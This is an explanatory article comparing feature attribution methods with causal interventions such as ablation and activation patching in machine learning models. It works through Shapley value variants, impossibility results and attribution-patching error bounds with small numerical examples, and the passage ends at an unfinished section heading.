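# Feature attributions and causal interventions in machine learning models: how to combine them and which to trust when they disagree

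## What attributions and interventions measure

A feature attribution is a set of scores, one for each input of a trained machine learning model, that divides responsibility for a single prediction among the inputs. For a model that decides loan applications, the scores might be 0.4 for income and −0.1 for age. For an image classifier, they usually appear as a heatmap laid over the picture. Researchers also score parts inside a model, such as single neurons, and the edges of a graph when the input is a graph. An intervention is an experiment on the same model in which someone sets an input or an internal part to a chosen value, lets the model recompute everything downstream, and records how much the output changes.

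People use feature attributions and causal interventions to find out which parts of a model matter for its predictions, and the two often disagree. Attribution methods also disagree with one another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means the same ordering of features, 0 means unrelated orderings). Some of this disagreement is error, but much of it arises because the methods calculate different things, as their formulas show.

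### Four attribution formulas

We can treat the model as a function f that takes a list of d numbers, x = (x₁, x₂, …), and returns one number, such as the probability of a class or its logit (the raw score from which the model computes the probability). Most methods also need a baseline b, an input that stands for the absence of the features, such as a black image or a list of zeros. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) justifies the baseline by noting that people assign blame to a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it.

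**Gradient times input** is the cheapest. The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes as xᵢ moves slightly and everything else stays still, and the score multiplies it by the feature's value:

xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

One backward pass through the network, the same computation used in training, gives the scores for all features at once. Multiplying each gradient by its input can change which feature scores highest. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) shows this with a linear example, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where C is an investor's capital in ten years and x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment returns much more per unit. But if the investor puts 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second, the products are 1,050 and 100, so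 most of the money comes from the first.

For a curved function, the gradient at x can be a poor guide to the effect of a large change in x. Sarpong and Commey give the example of f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but gradient times input is 0.034 because the curve is almost flat at x = 1.

**Integrated gradients**, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, deals with this by averaging the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

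(xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

This gives the full 0.993 on the flattening curve. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 points on the line.

**Occlusion** needs no gradient at all. It replaces one feature with its baseline value, runs the model again and subtracts:

f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to bᵢ)

This takes one run per feature, which is slow for images, so researchers usually slide a grey patch across the picture and record the drop at each position.

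The **Shapley value** comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide joint winnings among players. Here the features are the players. Start with no features, add them one at a time, note how far the output moves when feature i arrives, and average over every possible order of arrival. If v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are present, the score is

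φᵢ = Σ over all S without i of [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. The rule v is the value function. The simplest one fills in absent features from the baseline, and other choices give other scores. Shapley values also satisfy completeness. An exact calculation takes 2^d evaluations of v, which is generally out of reach above 20 features or so, and most software therefore samples.

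### One function, two answers

Take f = x₁·x₂ at the input (2, 3), with baseline (0, 0). The output is 6.

| Method | Working for x₁ | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2 · 3 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Occlusion | f(2, 3) − f(0, 3) = 6 − 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 · (average of 3α) = 2 · 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Shapley value | average of 0 (x₁ arrives first) and 6 (x₁ arrives second) | 3 | 3 | 6 |

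The scores differ by a factor of two even though every entry is exact and the example has no data, and therefore no correlations. Setting either number to zero makes the product zero, so occlusion gives each number the full 6. Scores from integrated gradients and the Shapley value must add up to 6, so each number gets 3.

The methods are more closely related than they appear in the table. Ancona and colleagues point out that occlusion also averages a gradient. It differs from integrated gradients only in how it treats the other feature. Occlusion moves x₁ from 0 to 2 while holding x₂ at 3, so the gradient with respect to x₁ is 3 throughout. Integrated gradients moves both features together, so that gradient rises from 0 to 3 and averages 1.5.

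Integrated gradients and the Shapley value do not always agree. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives 1 and 0, because x₁ is smaller than x₂ all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives ½ and ½, and occlusion gives 1 and 1. Sundararajan and colleagues, who compare the first two methods, call a preference between them "somewhat subjective". The baseline also matters. In the product example, moving it to (2, 0) changes the integrated gradients attributions from 3 and 3 to 0 and 6, because x₁ no longer differs from its baseline.

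In all these cases, nobody stated the quantity they wanted, which statisticians call the estimand. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, define it as the quantity that would answer the question of interest if one could compute it exactly, and distinguish it from the estimator, the procedure that approximates it. For a score on a model, the estimand has to specify the unit under study, the value that replaces it, the output measured, and what the score averages over. For example, "the fall in f when x₁ goes from 2 to 0 and x₂ stays at 3" is an estimand with a value of 6, whereas "the importance of x₁" specifies none of these things.

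### Interventions inside a model

A neural network computes its output in layers, and the intermediate numbers are its activations. The Stanford AI Lab uses Judea Pearl's notation, in which M_{Y←y} is the model M with the variables Y held at the values y while everything else runs as usual, so different choices of y give different experiments.

**Ablation** removes a part by putting a replacement value in its place, often zero. For a part with activation a, the effect is

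f(x) − f(x; a ← 0)

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) ablate features inside GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They find the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a long list of feature values, most of them zero on any given text. To ablate a feature, they set its value to zero, convert the list back into activations, and run the remaining layers. They track the difference between the model's logits for "wonderful" and "awful".

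**Activation patching** takes the replacement value from another run of the same model, on a contrasting input x′:

f(x; a ← a(x′)) − f(x)

The Stanford AI Lab illustrates a causal intervention with a network that adds three numbers. The network returns 9 for (1, 3, 5) and 15 for (4, 5, 6). To test whether one hidden unit holds the sum of the first two numbers, the first input is run again with that unit's activation copied from the second run. If the unit does hold that sum, its value is now 4 + 5 = 9, and the network adds the remaining 5 and returns 14. In a language model, the same operation might copy an activation from a run on "The Colosseum is in" into a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in", to see whether the output changes from "Paris" to "Rome".

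Patching can also restore a behaviour that the experimenter has disrupted. In causal tracing, the example used in the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), the experimenter corrupts a prompt about the Space Needle, restores one activation from the clean run, and measures how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns. The survey ranks such experiments as the gold standard for locating a behaviour in a model, but also describes them as computationally heavy. According to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), testing components individually takes one run each, while testing every combination of n components takes 2ⁿ runs, since their effects need not add up. Attribution patching is appealing because it takes less computation, using gradients to estimate what activation patching would find.

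### Observing a value and setting it

Pearl's work on causality distinguishes between how often B occurs when A happens to have a certain value and how often B occurs when someone sets A to that value. Pearl writes the act of setting A as do(A).

Joshi and colleagues apply this to chatbots that refuse harmful requests. Suppose the activations h at some layer predict refusal very well. This observation, p(refusal | h), supports the claim that refusal is decodable from the layer, but it doesn't establish that the layer contributes to refusal. An earlier layer might encode another concept that causes both h and the refusal, in which case changing h would not affect refusal. Testing this requires replacing h and comparing the refusal rates, p(refusal | do(h)). A change in the rate shows that intervening on the layer affects refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that the layer is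 the only mechanism, because refusal may also arise through other routes.

Pearl puts a third rung above these two, for questions about what would have happened in one particular case. Joshi and colleagues hold that ordinary patching does not reach it. That seems strict for a deterministic network, since one can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. Their caution is easier to accept when a claim extends beyond that run, to other prompts or to what a layer "encodes".

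### Necessity, sufficiency and faithfulness

A part is necessary for an output if removing it changes the output, and sufficient if keeping only that part preserves the output. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, define both as probabilities. Necessity is how often changing only the feature changes the prediction, among cases with a given feature value and prediction. Sufficiency is how often the model makes that prediction when the feature is set to that value and the others vary.

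Their example has three yes-or-no features and outputs 1 when 0.4·x₁ + 0.1·x₂ + 0.1·x₃ is at least 0.5. If all eight inputs are equally likely, x₁ = 1 has necessity 1, because no input reaches 0.5 without it. Its sufficiency is only ¾, because the total is just 0.4 when x₂ and x₃ are both 0. For x₂ = 1, necessity and sufficiency are both ½. Setting x₂ to 0 flips the output at (1, 1, 0) but not at (1, 1, 1), where x₃ keeps the total at 0.5.

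High attribution scores guarantee neither property. Mothilal and colleagues tested LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs on altered copies of an input, and SHAP, a widely used family of Shapley estimates. On two datasets of income and credit decisions, they found more ways to flip a prediction by changing features outside the top three than by changing the top three. This is weaker evidence against the methods than it seems, because there are more features outside the top three.

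Faithfulness, the more general term, is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. Researchers usually contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to people. If a classifier recognises an animal by the grass behind it, a heatmap centred on the animal is plausible but unfaithful. Faithfulness also depends on which quantity the explanation is meant to estimate. In the product example, the score of 3 for x₁ is faithful as a share of the output but wrong as a prediction of how much the output changes when x₁ is set to zero.

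### In what sense attributions are correlational

The word "correlational" covers several different complaints about attribution methods. Xie and Al-Moubayed call the methods correlational, and Joshi and colleagues call their evidence "associational throughout". But the Stanford AI Lab lists deleting a feature (Y←0) as an intervention and adds that many attribution methods fit the same description.

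Some scores depend on correlations in the data. A Shapley value can use a value function that averages the model's output over cases that share the known feature values. If x₂ always equals x₁ in the data, then x₂ gets half the credit even if the model ignores x₂.

Gradient scores can mislead in a different way, through extrapolation. A gradient is computed from the model's equations, without a dataset, and describes exactly the effect of an infinitesimal change. It can be wrong when used to predict the effect of a large change.

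The complaint is strongest when the attribution explains a different model from the one the intervention changes. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the sentiment of film reviews from GPT-2's internal features. Their attribution scores explain the probe, but their ablations change GPT-2 itself. A probe learns which features correlate with positive reviews, whether or not GPT-2 uses them.

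Joshi and colleagues give another reason, which is that attribution does not intervene on the process that generated the data. This is a valid caution about drawing conclusions about the world, since changing the income field on a loan form does not change the applicant's income. But ablating a neuron does not intervene on that process either, so this reason does not distinguish attributions from interventions on the model.

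Some attribution methods are themselves interventions. Occlusion is ablation applied to the input. A Shapley value computed by replacing absent features with baseline values is an average over many such ablations, and the review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes Shapley attribution as a form of occlusion analysis. When someone reports that an attribution and an intervention disagree, it is worth checking whether both results came from interventions that used different replacement values or changed different parts of the model.

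### Three sources of disagreement

The first possibility is that the two numbers measure different quantities, as the 3 and the 6 do for x₁·x₂. Sarpong and Commey apply this principle to comparisons between attributions. They hold that when methods differ in value function, baseline, path or way of perturbing the input, a disagreement between them reflects those choices and provides no information about the model.

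The two numbers can also disagree because one is a poor estimate of the quantity they both measure. On the flattening curve, gradient times input gives 0.034 as an estimate of the effect of returning x to zero, but the true effect is nearly thirty times larger.

The remaining possibility is that the intervention misleads. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this concern about testing attributions by altering pixels, since the score may fall simply because the network was never trained on such images. Even an exact intervention can lead to a wrong conclusion. In the threshold model, removing x₂ at (1, 1, 1) has no effect, even though the model uses x₂.

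## Whether a Shapley score describes the model or the world

Many Shapley methods use a value function that averages the model's output over a range of values for the missing features, instead of filling them in from a single baseline input. Researchers disagree about which values belong in the average. The choice makes no difference if the features are independent, but in most real datasets they are correlated, and different choices can then produce quite different scores for the same model and prediction.

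### Three value functions

Suppose a bank's model uses income, savings and age, and we know only that the applicant earns 80,000. We write x for the applicant, X for a person drawn at random from the data, S for the known features (here, income), R for the rest (savings and age), and E for an average.

Conditional Shapley values, which some papers call observational, take the missing savings and age from people who earn the same amount:

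v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Marginal Shapley values take them from everybody, whatever they earn:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

Causal Shapley values use the savings and age that the applicant would have if someone set the income to 80,000:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) proposed the causal version in *Causal Shapley Values*. This version needs a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each feature to the features it affects. For example, income probably affects savings but can't affect age.

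### Two correlated features

Our example model is f = x₁, which ignores its second input. The two features are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.8. We want to explain why the output at (1, 1) is 1 when the average output is 0.

The scores depend on v({2}), the expected output when we know only that x₂ = 1. Among cases with x₂ = 1, x₁ averages 0.8, so the conditional value function gives 0.8. The marginal value function draws x₁ from all cases and gives 0. The Shapley value of x₂ is the average of what x₂ adds when it is included first (0.8 for the conditional function, 0 for the marginal) and what it adds after x₁ (0 for both).

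| Value function | v({1}) | v({2}) | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Marginal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Causal, if x₂ causes x₁ | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Causal, if x₁ causes x₂ or something else causes both | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Setting x₂ to any other number leaves the model's output at 1, which the marginal scores predict and the conditional scores do not. The conditional score of 0.4 for x₂ is still calculated correctly. It measures how much learning the value of x₂ changes the best guess of the output, and learning that x₂ = 1 raises that guess from 0 to 0.8.

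The causal scores depend on why the features are correlated. If x₂ causes x₁, then setting x₂ in the world changes x₁, which changes the model's output. Heskes and colleagues work out a general version of this example and split each score into a direct effect, which comes from the model's use of the feature, and an indirect effect, which passes through other features. The 0.4 for x₂ is entirely indirect. Marginal scores contain only direct effects.

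They think that people usually want the indirect effect too. In their example, season affects temperature, temperature affects bike rentals, and the model predicts rentals from temperature alone. Two days reach 13 °C, one in autumn and one in winter. Marginal scores explain the two predictions identically, although 13 °C is warm for winter and cool for autumn. This complaint is reasonable if the explanation is meant to cover bike rentals, but less convincing if it is meant to cover the model, which gives the same output on both days because its only input is the same.

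Even with the graph settled, the indirect credit can be divided in different ways. The usual average over all orders of arrival splits it evenly. "Asymmetric" Shapley values use only the orders in which causes arrive before their effects, so if x₂ causes x₁ they give 0.8 to x₂ and 0.2 to x₁. Heskes and colleagues point out a drawback. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two random bits is 1. When the output is 1, each bit gets a score of ¼. Adding an arrow of zero strength from the first bit to the second changes nothing in the data, but it changes the asymmetric scores to 0 for the first bit and ½ for the second.

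### Two meanings of "interventional"

Much of the literature calls marginal Shapley values "interventional", which is confusing because the causal version is the one with do( ) in its formula. The name comes from Janzing and colleagues, who also start from the do( ) formula. They distinguish a feature in the world, such as a person's income, from the number someone types into the model. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, draw this as a graph in which each real feature has an arrow to its own model input and the inputs have no arrows between them. Changing one input does not change the others, so the missing inputs keep their ordinary distribution and the do( ) formula reduces to the marginal one.

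Heskes and colleagues intervene on the features in the world and don't treat the model's inputs as separate from them, so a change in income carries through to savings before the model makes its prediction. They called their Shapley values "causal" because "interventional" already referred to changing the model's inputs directly.

Both groups apply the do-operator correctly, but to different systems. In papers, "interventional SHAP" nearly always refers to changing the model's inputs. The rest of this section uses "marginal" for that version.

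### Choosing by purpose

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the question. In their view, marginal values suit questions about a particular model, and conditional values suit questions about the data it learned from.

Their example of the first kind is a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they ranked the features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values. Following each ranking, they replaced up to ten feature values with the dataset average, one after another, and tracked the predicted log odds of default. The log odds fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

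This result was nearly guaranteed, because the marginal score of feature i in a linear model is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is the feature's weight and μᵢ its average. The log odds fall by exactly this amount when feature i is set to its average. The experiment confirms that marginal scores predict the effects of interventions on the model's inputs, but it provides little evidence about what applicants can do. For example, one of the features is age, which applicants cannot change.

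For the second kind of question, Chen and colleagues used gene expression data from patients with leukaemia. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise, so they knew which genes affected the response. They then fitted a Lasso model, a linear regression that sets many of its weights to zero. When several genes rise and fall together, Lasso tends to keep one and drop the others, including some of the 40. Conditional Shapley values give the dropped genes some credit, and ranking genes by these values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values.

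Conditional values look better here partly because Lasso is poorly suited to the task. Chen and colleagues found that marginal values also spread credit across correlated genes when the model is Elastic Net, a regression that spreads weight over those genes. Conditional values also credit any gene that is correlated with a useful one, whether or not it affects the drug response. That is acceptable for their intended use, which is choosing genes to test in the laboratory.

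In a third example, Chen and colleagues predicted death within five years for 25,535 people in a US health survey, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. Body mass index gets a marginal Shapley value of zero because the model doesn't use it, but conditional values give it some of the credit because it is correlated with features the model does use. An auditor could use conditional values to check whether a model relies on stand-ins for a protected characteristic, although Chen and colleagues say a plain correlation analysis could find them too.

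A feature can get a high score from a method that is "true to the data" without being related to the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews proofs that both marginal and conditional SHAP give credit to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome but help the model to use another feature. Suppose x₁ is the signal plus some noise, x₂ is a measurement of the noise alone, and signal and noise are both standard normal. The best model is x₁ − x₂, which recovers the signal exactly. If the signal is 1 and the noise is −1, then x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1. Marginal values give 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, and conditional values give ½ to each. Both methods credit x₂, which carries no information about the signal by itself. This credit is a fair description of the model, since changing x₂ does change the output, but it is not evidence that x₂ is a marker for the outcome.

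### Inputs that cannot occur

Marginal values have their own problem: they combine feature values that never occur together. To compute v({2}) in the correlated example, the marginal method holds x₂ at 1 and draws x₁ from the whole population, so it often uses values such as x₁ = −1. Among real cases with x₂ = 1, x₁ has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so −1 is three standard deviations below the mean. This is harmless when f = x₁ everywhere. But a trained network can output almost anything on inputs unlike its training data, and the marginal scores include those outputs.

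An attacker can exploit this. Taufiq and colleagues describe an attack by Slack and colleagues on a classifier that relies entirely on a sensitive feature such as race. The attacker changes the classifier's behaviour only on unrealistic inputs, so its decisions about real people stay the same, but the Shapley values no longer attribute those decisions to race.

Taufiq and colleagues propose to keep the interventional formula and discard the unrealistic combinations:

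v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z ]

Z is the region of inputs where real data lie, known as the data manifold. In practice, a second classifier is trained to recognise inputs in Z, and the average includes only the inputs it accepts.

Taufiq and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, with a classifier that uses only race inside Z and only two irrelevant columns outside it. With marginal values, the irrelevant columns ranked first for more defendants than race did. Conditional values failed in the same way, because the researchers had made the irrelevant columns correlate with race. With the restricted values, race ranked first for most defendants and the irrelevant columns never did. The test favours the restricted values, though, because the same region Z defines both the attack and the defence. An attacker who used a different boundary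 would be harder to catch.

The restriction can also reduce accuracy. In a simulation with two features correlated at 0.85 and a model that uses only the first, the restricted values ranked the unused feature higher in 4% of cases, compared with none for unrestricted causal values and more than 30% for conditional values. But when Taufiq and colleagues changed the model outside the region that holds 99.9% of the data, the unrestricted values ranked the second feature higher in more than half the cases, compared with about 10% for the restricted values.

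In the correlated example, if Z is the smallest region that holds 99.9% of the data, the formula gives 0.91 to x₁ and 0.09 to x₂. If Z holds 95%, the scores are 0.78 and 0.22. A smaller Z gives x₂ more credit for its correlation with x₁, even though the model ignores x₂. The method doesn't fix the size of Z, so anyone who reports these scores should also report which Z they used.

### What complete and linear scores cannot tell

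*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large class of methods, we cannot safely infer from a positive score that raising the feature raises the output, or from a score of zero that the feature doesn't matter. This holds even when the features are independent and every input is realistic.

A small example shows why. A model has one input, the baseline is 0, and we want to explain x = 1. With only one feature, completeness forces the score to equal f(1) − f(0). Compare two models:

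- Model A is f(x) = x.
- Model B is f(x) = 1.5x up to x = 0.8, and f(x) = 2 − x after that.

Models A and B both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 1, so both get a Shapley score of 1. A small increase in x raises model A's output and lowers model B's, but we can't infer this difference from their identical scores.

The theorem extends this to any number of features for methods that are complete (counting from the average output if there are several baseline inputs) and linear. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and marginal SHAP satisfy both conditions. Conditional values are not linear in this sense when features are correlated, as the 0.4 for an ignored feature shows. But models A and B still get the same score under all three value functions, because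 the three coincide when there is only one feature.

The first assumption is that the baseline puts some weight outside the small neighbourhood of x that the question is about. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near x with a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

Now suppose someone uses the scores to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near x, for example "rising" and "falling". Call the guaranteed chance of recognising a falling model the sensitivity, and the guaranteed chance of recognising a rising model the specificity. Then, for every possible decision rule based on the scores,

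sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin flip achieves exactly 1. The proof builds pairs like A and B. For any behaviour near x and any score, there is a model that has both.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply this to two common uses of attribution. One is recourse, or telling people which way to change a feature to get a better decision. The other is checking whether a model reacts to something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. They also cite a study of cancer trials that treated Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival results. The theorem shows that the scores alone couldn't support this conclusion, though it doesn't show that the conclusion was false.

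These guarantees are worst-case, and real networks may not look like model B. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the scores also fail outside the worst case. For a simple family of polynomial models with a randomly drawn coefficient, they prove that the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, moved single features by up to 10% of their range, and compared the results with what the scores had implied. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

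I would put more weight on the tabular results. In the image tests each feature was a single pixel, and people rarely need to know what one pixel does.

The theorems still allow several ways to learn how a model behaves. Most attribution methods recover the behaviour of linear models, and the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. Anyone who can run the model can also test changes to its inputs directly. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough random trials will detect whether a model reacts to a feature, provided that its output cannot change too steeply. In one example, they estimate that checking ten features with over 90% sensitivity takes roughly 20,000 runs. That is a lot of computation, but it is a worst-case figure for a method that requires few assumptions about the model.

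The scores are still meaningful, since 1 is the correct difference between model B's output at x = 1 and its output at the baseline.

### From the model to the world

Running a model repeatedly can establish what the model does, but that may be the wrong answer for someone who wants to change an outcome. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues in the SHAP documentation, gives a good example. They simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription business and trained a model to predict who would renew. Because they wrote the simulation, they knew each feature's true effect.

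According to SHAP, customers who report more bugs are more likely to renew, and customers with larger discounts are less likely to. In the simulation, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, and a discount makes it slightly more likely. Both SHAP patterns come from how much the customer needs the product, which the model can't see. Customers who need it more report more bugs and renew more often, and the sales team gives them smaller discounts.

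SHAP describes the model correctly here, since raising the number of reported bugs in the model's input will generally raise the predicted chance of renewal. An exact intervention on the model is therefore misleading about customers in the same way as the attribution. Causal Shapley values would not remove this error, even with a correct graph, because they still average the output of the same fitted model.

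Observed variables can also make SHAP scores differ from causal effects. Advertising has no effect on renewal in the simulation, but SHAP gives it a positive one because advertising spend closely tracks monthly usage and recent upgrades, which do matter, and the model used it as a summary of the two. SHAP understates the effect of sales calls because part of that effect runs through later interactions with the customer, which are also in the model and receive some of the attribution. SHAP gets the effect of the regional economy about right, since the economy is independent of the other variables.

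Dillon and colleagues fix the advertising result with double machine learning. This method predicts advertising spend and renewal separately from the other features, then tests whether the unexplained part of spend predicts the unexplained part of renewal. It correctly finds no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). For discounts, the same method wrongly estimates a large negative effect because nobody measured how much each customer needs the product. Dillon and colleagues recommend a randomised experiment in such cases.

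Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, try to estimate effects in the world directly, without explaining a fitted model at all. The quantity they want for each feature is

τᵢ = ( E[Y | do(Xᵢ = +1)] − E[Y | do(Xᵢ = −1)] ) / σ_Y

where Y is the real outcome, σ_Y is its standard deviation, and +1 and −1 are one standard deviation above and below the feature's average. FADO is a neural network that takes a whole table of data and returns an estimate of τ for every column. Flaxman and colleagues trained it on simulated tables from eleven families of causal systems, in which they could calculate the true effects.

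The comparison with SHAP used five small causal structures, with 50 random versions of each. The SHAP scores are on a different scale from the effects, so only their patterns can be compared directly.

| Structure | Feature | True effect | SHAP | FADO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ causes Y | X₁ | 1.33 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Z causes both X₁ and Y | X₁ | 0 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| X₁ causes X₂, which causes Y | X₁ | 1.08 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
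| X₁ causes X₂, which causes Y | X₂ | 1.58 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Y causes X₁ | X₁ | 0 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| X₁ and Y both cause C | C | 0 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

SHAP gives the same score of 0.52 to a cause of Y and to a consequence of Y, because both predict Y equally well. It gives almost nothing to X₁ when X₁ acts through X₂, because X₁ doesn't improve the predictions of a model that already includes X₂. FADO distinguishes these cases, although it underestimates the real effects by up to half.

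In a larger comparison on simulated data, SHAP scores had a correlation of 0.34 to 0.64 with the true effects, depending on the setting, and FADO scores had a correlation of 0.79 to 0.98. This test also favoured FADO, because the test data came from the same kinds of simulation as its training data. Do-Shapley, which must be given the true causal system in advance, did better than FADO when there were hidden common causes.

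FADO's results on real data are mixed. In 124 randomised trials, its estimates of the treatment effect had a correlation of 0.85 with the trials' own estimates. But Flaxman and colleagues also tested it on an e-mail marketing experiment after adding a noisy copy of the outcome to the data. This is the "Y causes X₁" structure, which FADO handled perfectly in simulation. Here it estimated an effect of 1.03 for the copy, when the truth was 0, and missed the effect of the e-mail itself. In a laboratory device with lights and sensors, it estimated an effect of 0.92 for a passive sensor with no effect on the outcome and 0.66 for the blue light, whose true effect was 1.70. Flaxman and colleagues say that FADO's effect sizes are not accurate. Its rankings are more useful, but these two failures are a reason to check the rankings against an experiment before acting on them.

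A better network or more data would not remove all of the difficulty. When all the relationships are linear and all the noise is normally distributed, different causal systems can produce identical data, and FADO's accuracy drops in that setting. For the pair of features with a correlation of 0.8, for example, the data look the same whether x₂ causes x₁ or x₁ causes x₂, so the data alone can't determine whether the causal Shapley value of x₂ is 0.4 or 0.

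## Gradient scores as estimates of an intervention's effect

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component, which becomes impractical in large models. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note that the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Patching each one would take 2.7 billion runs for a single pair of prompts. Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced in *Attribution Patching*, estimates all of these effects from gradients.

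### Attribution patching as a Taylor estimate

Let a be a component's activation on the original prompt, a′ its activation on the contrasting prompt, and δ = a′ − a the shift between them. Write M(a) for the model's output as this one activation varies and the rest of the prompt stays fixed. Activation patching measures

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

A Taylor expansion writes this change as a term proportional to δ, a term proportional to its square, and so on. Attribution patching keeps only the first term, where ∇M is the gradient of M at a:

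Δ̂ = ∇M · δ

Apart from the sign, this is gradient times input applied to an internal activation, with a′ as the baseline. It estimates only the effect of replacing the activation with a′, so it shouldn't be compared with an ablation that sets the activation to zero.

One run on each prompt gives every a and a′, so two forward passes and one backward pass can score any number of components. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended the method to the connections between components, called edges. Their version, edge attribution patching, multiplies the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component's input. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, scored all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 Small in 1.6 seconds, using 100 examples and one GPU.

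### The error in the estimate

Zhang and Wang split the error into two parts:

Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M at a, and δᵀHδ measures how sharply the output curves in the direction of the patch. Φ is the remaining error. If the Hessian exists and varies continuously along the straight line from a to a′, and changes by at most L₃ per unit of distance from a, then Φ is no larger than L₃‖δ‖³/6. Halving δ cuts the Hessian term to a quarter and the bound on Φ to an eighth.

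If M(a) = a², a patch that moves the activation from a = 1 to a = 3 (δ = 2) changes M by 9 − 1 = 8. The gradient at 1 is 2, so attribution patching gives an estimate of 2 · 2 = 4. The second derivative is 2, so the quadratic term is ½ · 2 · 2² = 4. Adding it gives exactly 8 because the third derivative of a² is zero. If we patch in the opposite direction, from 3 to 1, the true change is −8 and the estimate is 6 · (−2) = −12. Attribution patching therefore underestimates the size of the change in one direction and overestimates it in the other.

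The reliability score compares the quadratic term with the estimate itself:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

For a² it is 8 / (2 · 4) = 1, and the error is indeed as large as the estimate. In general, the relative error |Δ − Δ̂| / |Δ̂| lies between (1 − α)R and (1 + α)R, where

α = L₃‖δ‖³ / (3|δᵀHδ|)

This is the largest possible ratio of the leftover part to the quadratic part. The bound requires the smoothness condition above, a nonzero estimate and quadratic term, and α below 1. For a², α is zero, so R equals the relative error exactly.

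The correction fails for a ReLU, the function max(0, a), when a = −1 and δ = 3. The patch moves the activation to 2, so the true change is 2. The gradient and curvature are both zero at −1 because the function is flat there. Attribution patching therefore gives 0, the correction adds 0, and the reliability score is 0/0. A ReLU violates the smoothness condition because it has a corner at zero. The correction can also fail for smooth functions that are nearly flat where the patch starts and steep further along, since L₃ is then large and the bound is too loose to be much use.

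Zhang and Wang's multi-step version divides the patch into K equal steps and recalculates the gradient and curvature at the start of each, which reduces the upper bound on the remaining error by a factor of K². In the ReLU example, five steps of 0.6 start at −1, −0.4, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.4. The gradient is 0 at the first two points and 1 at the last three, so the estimate is 3 · 0.6 = 1.8.

### What the correction costs

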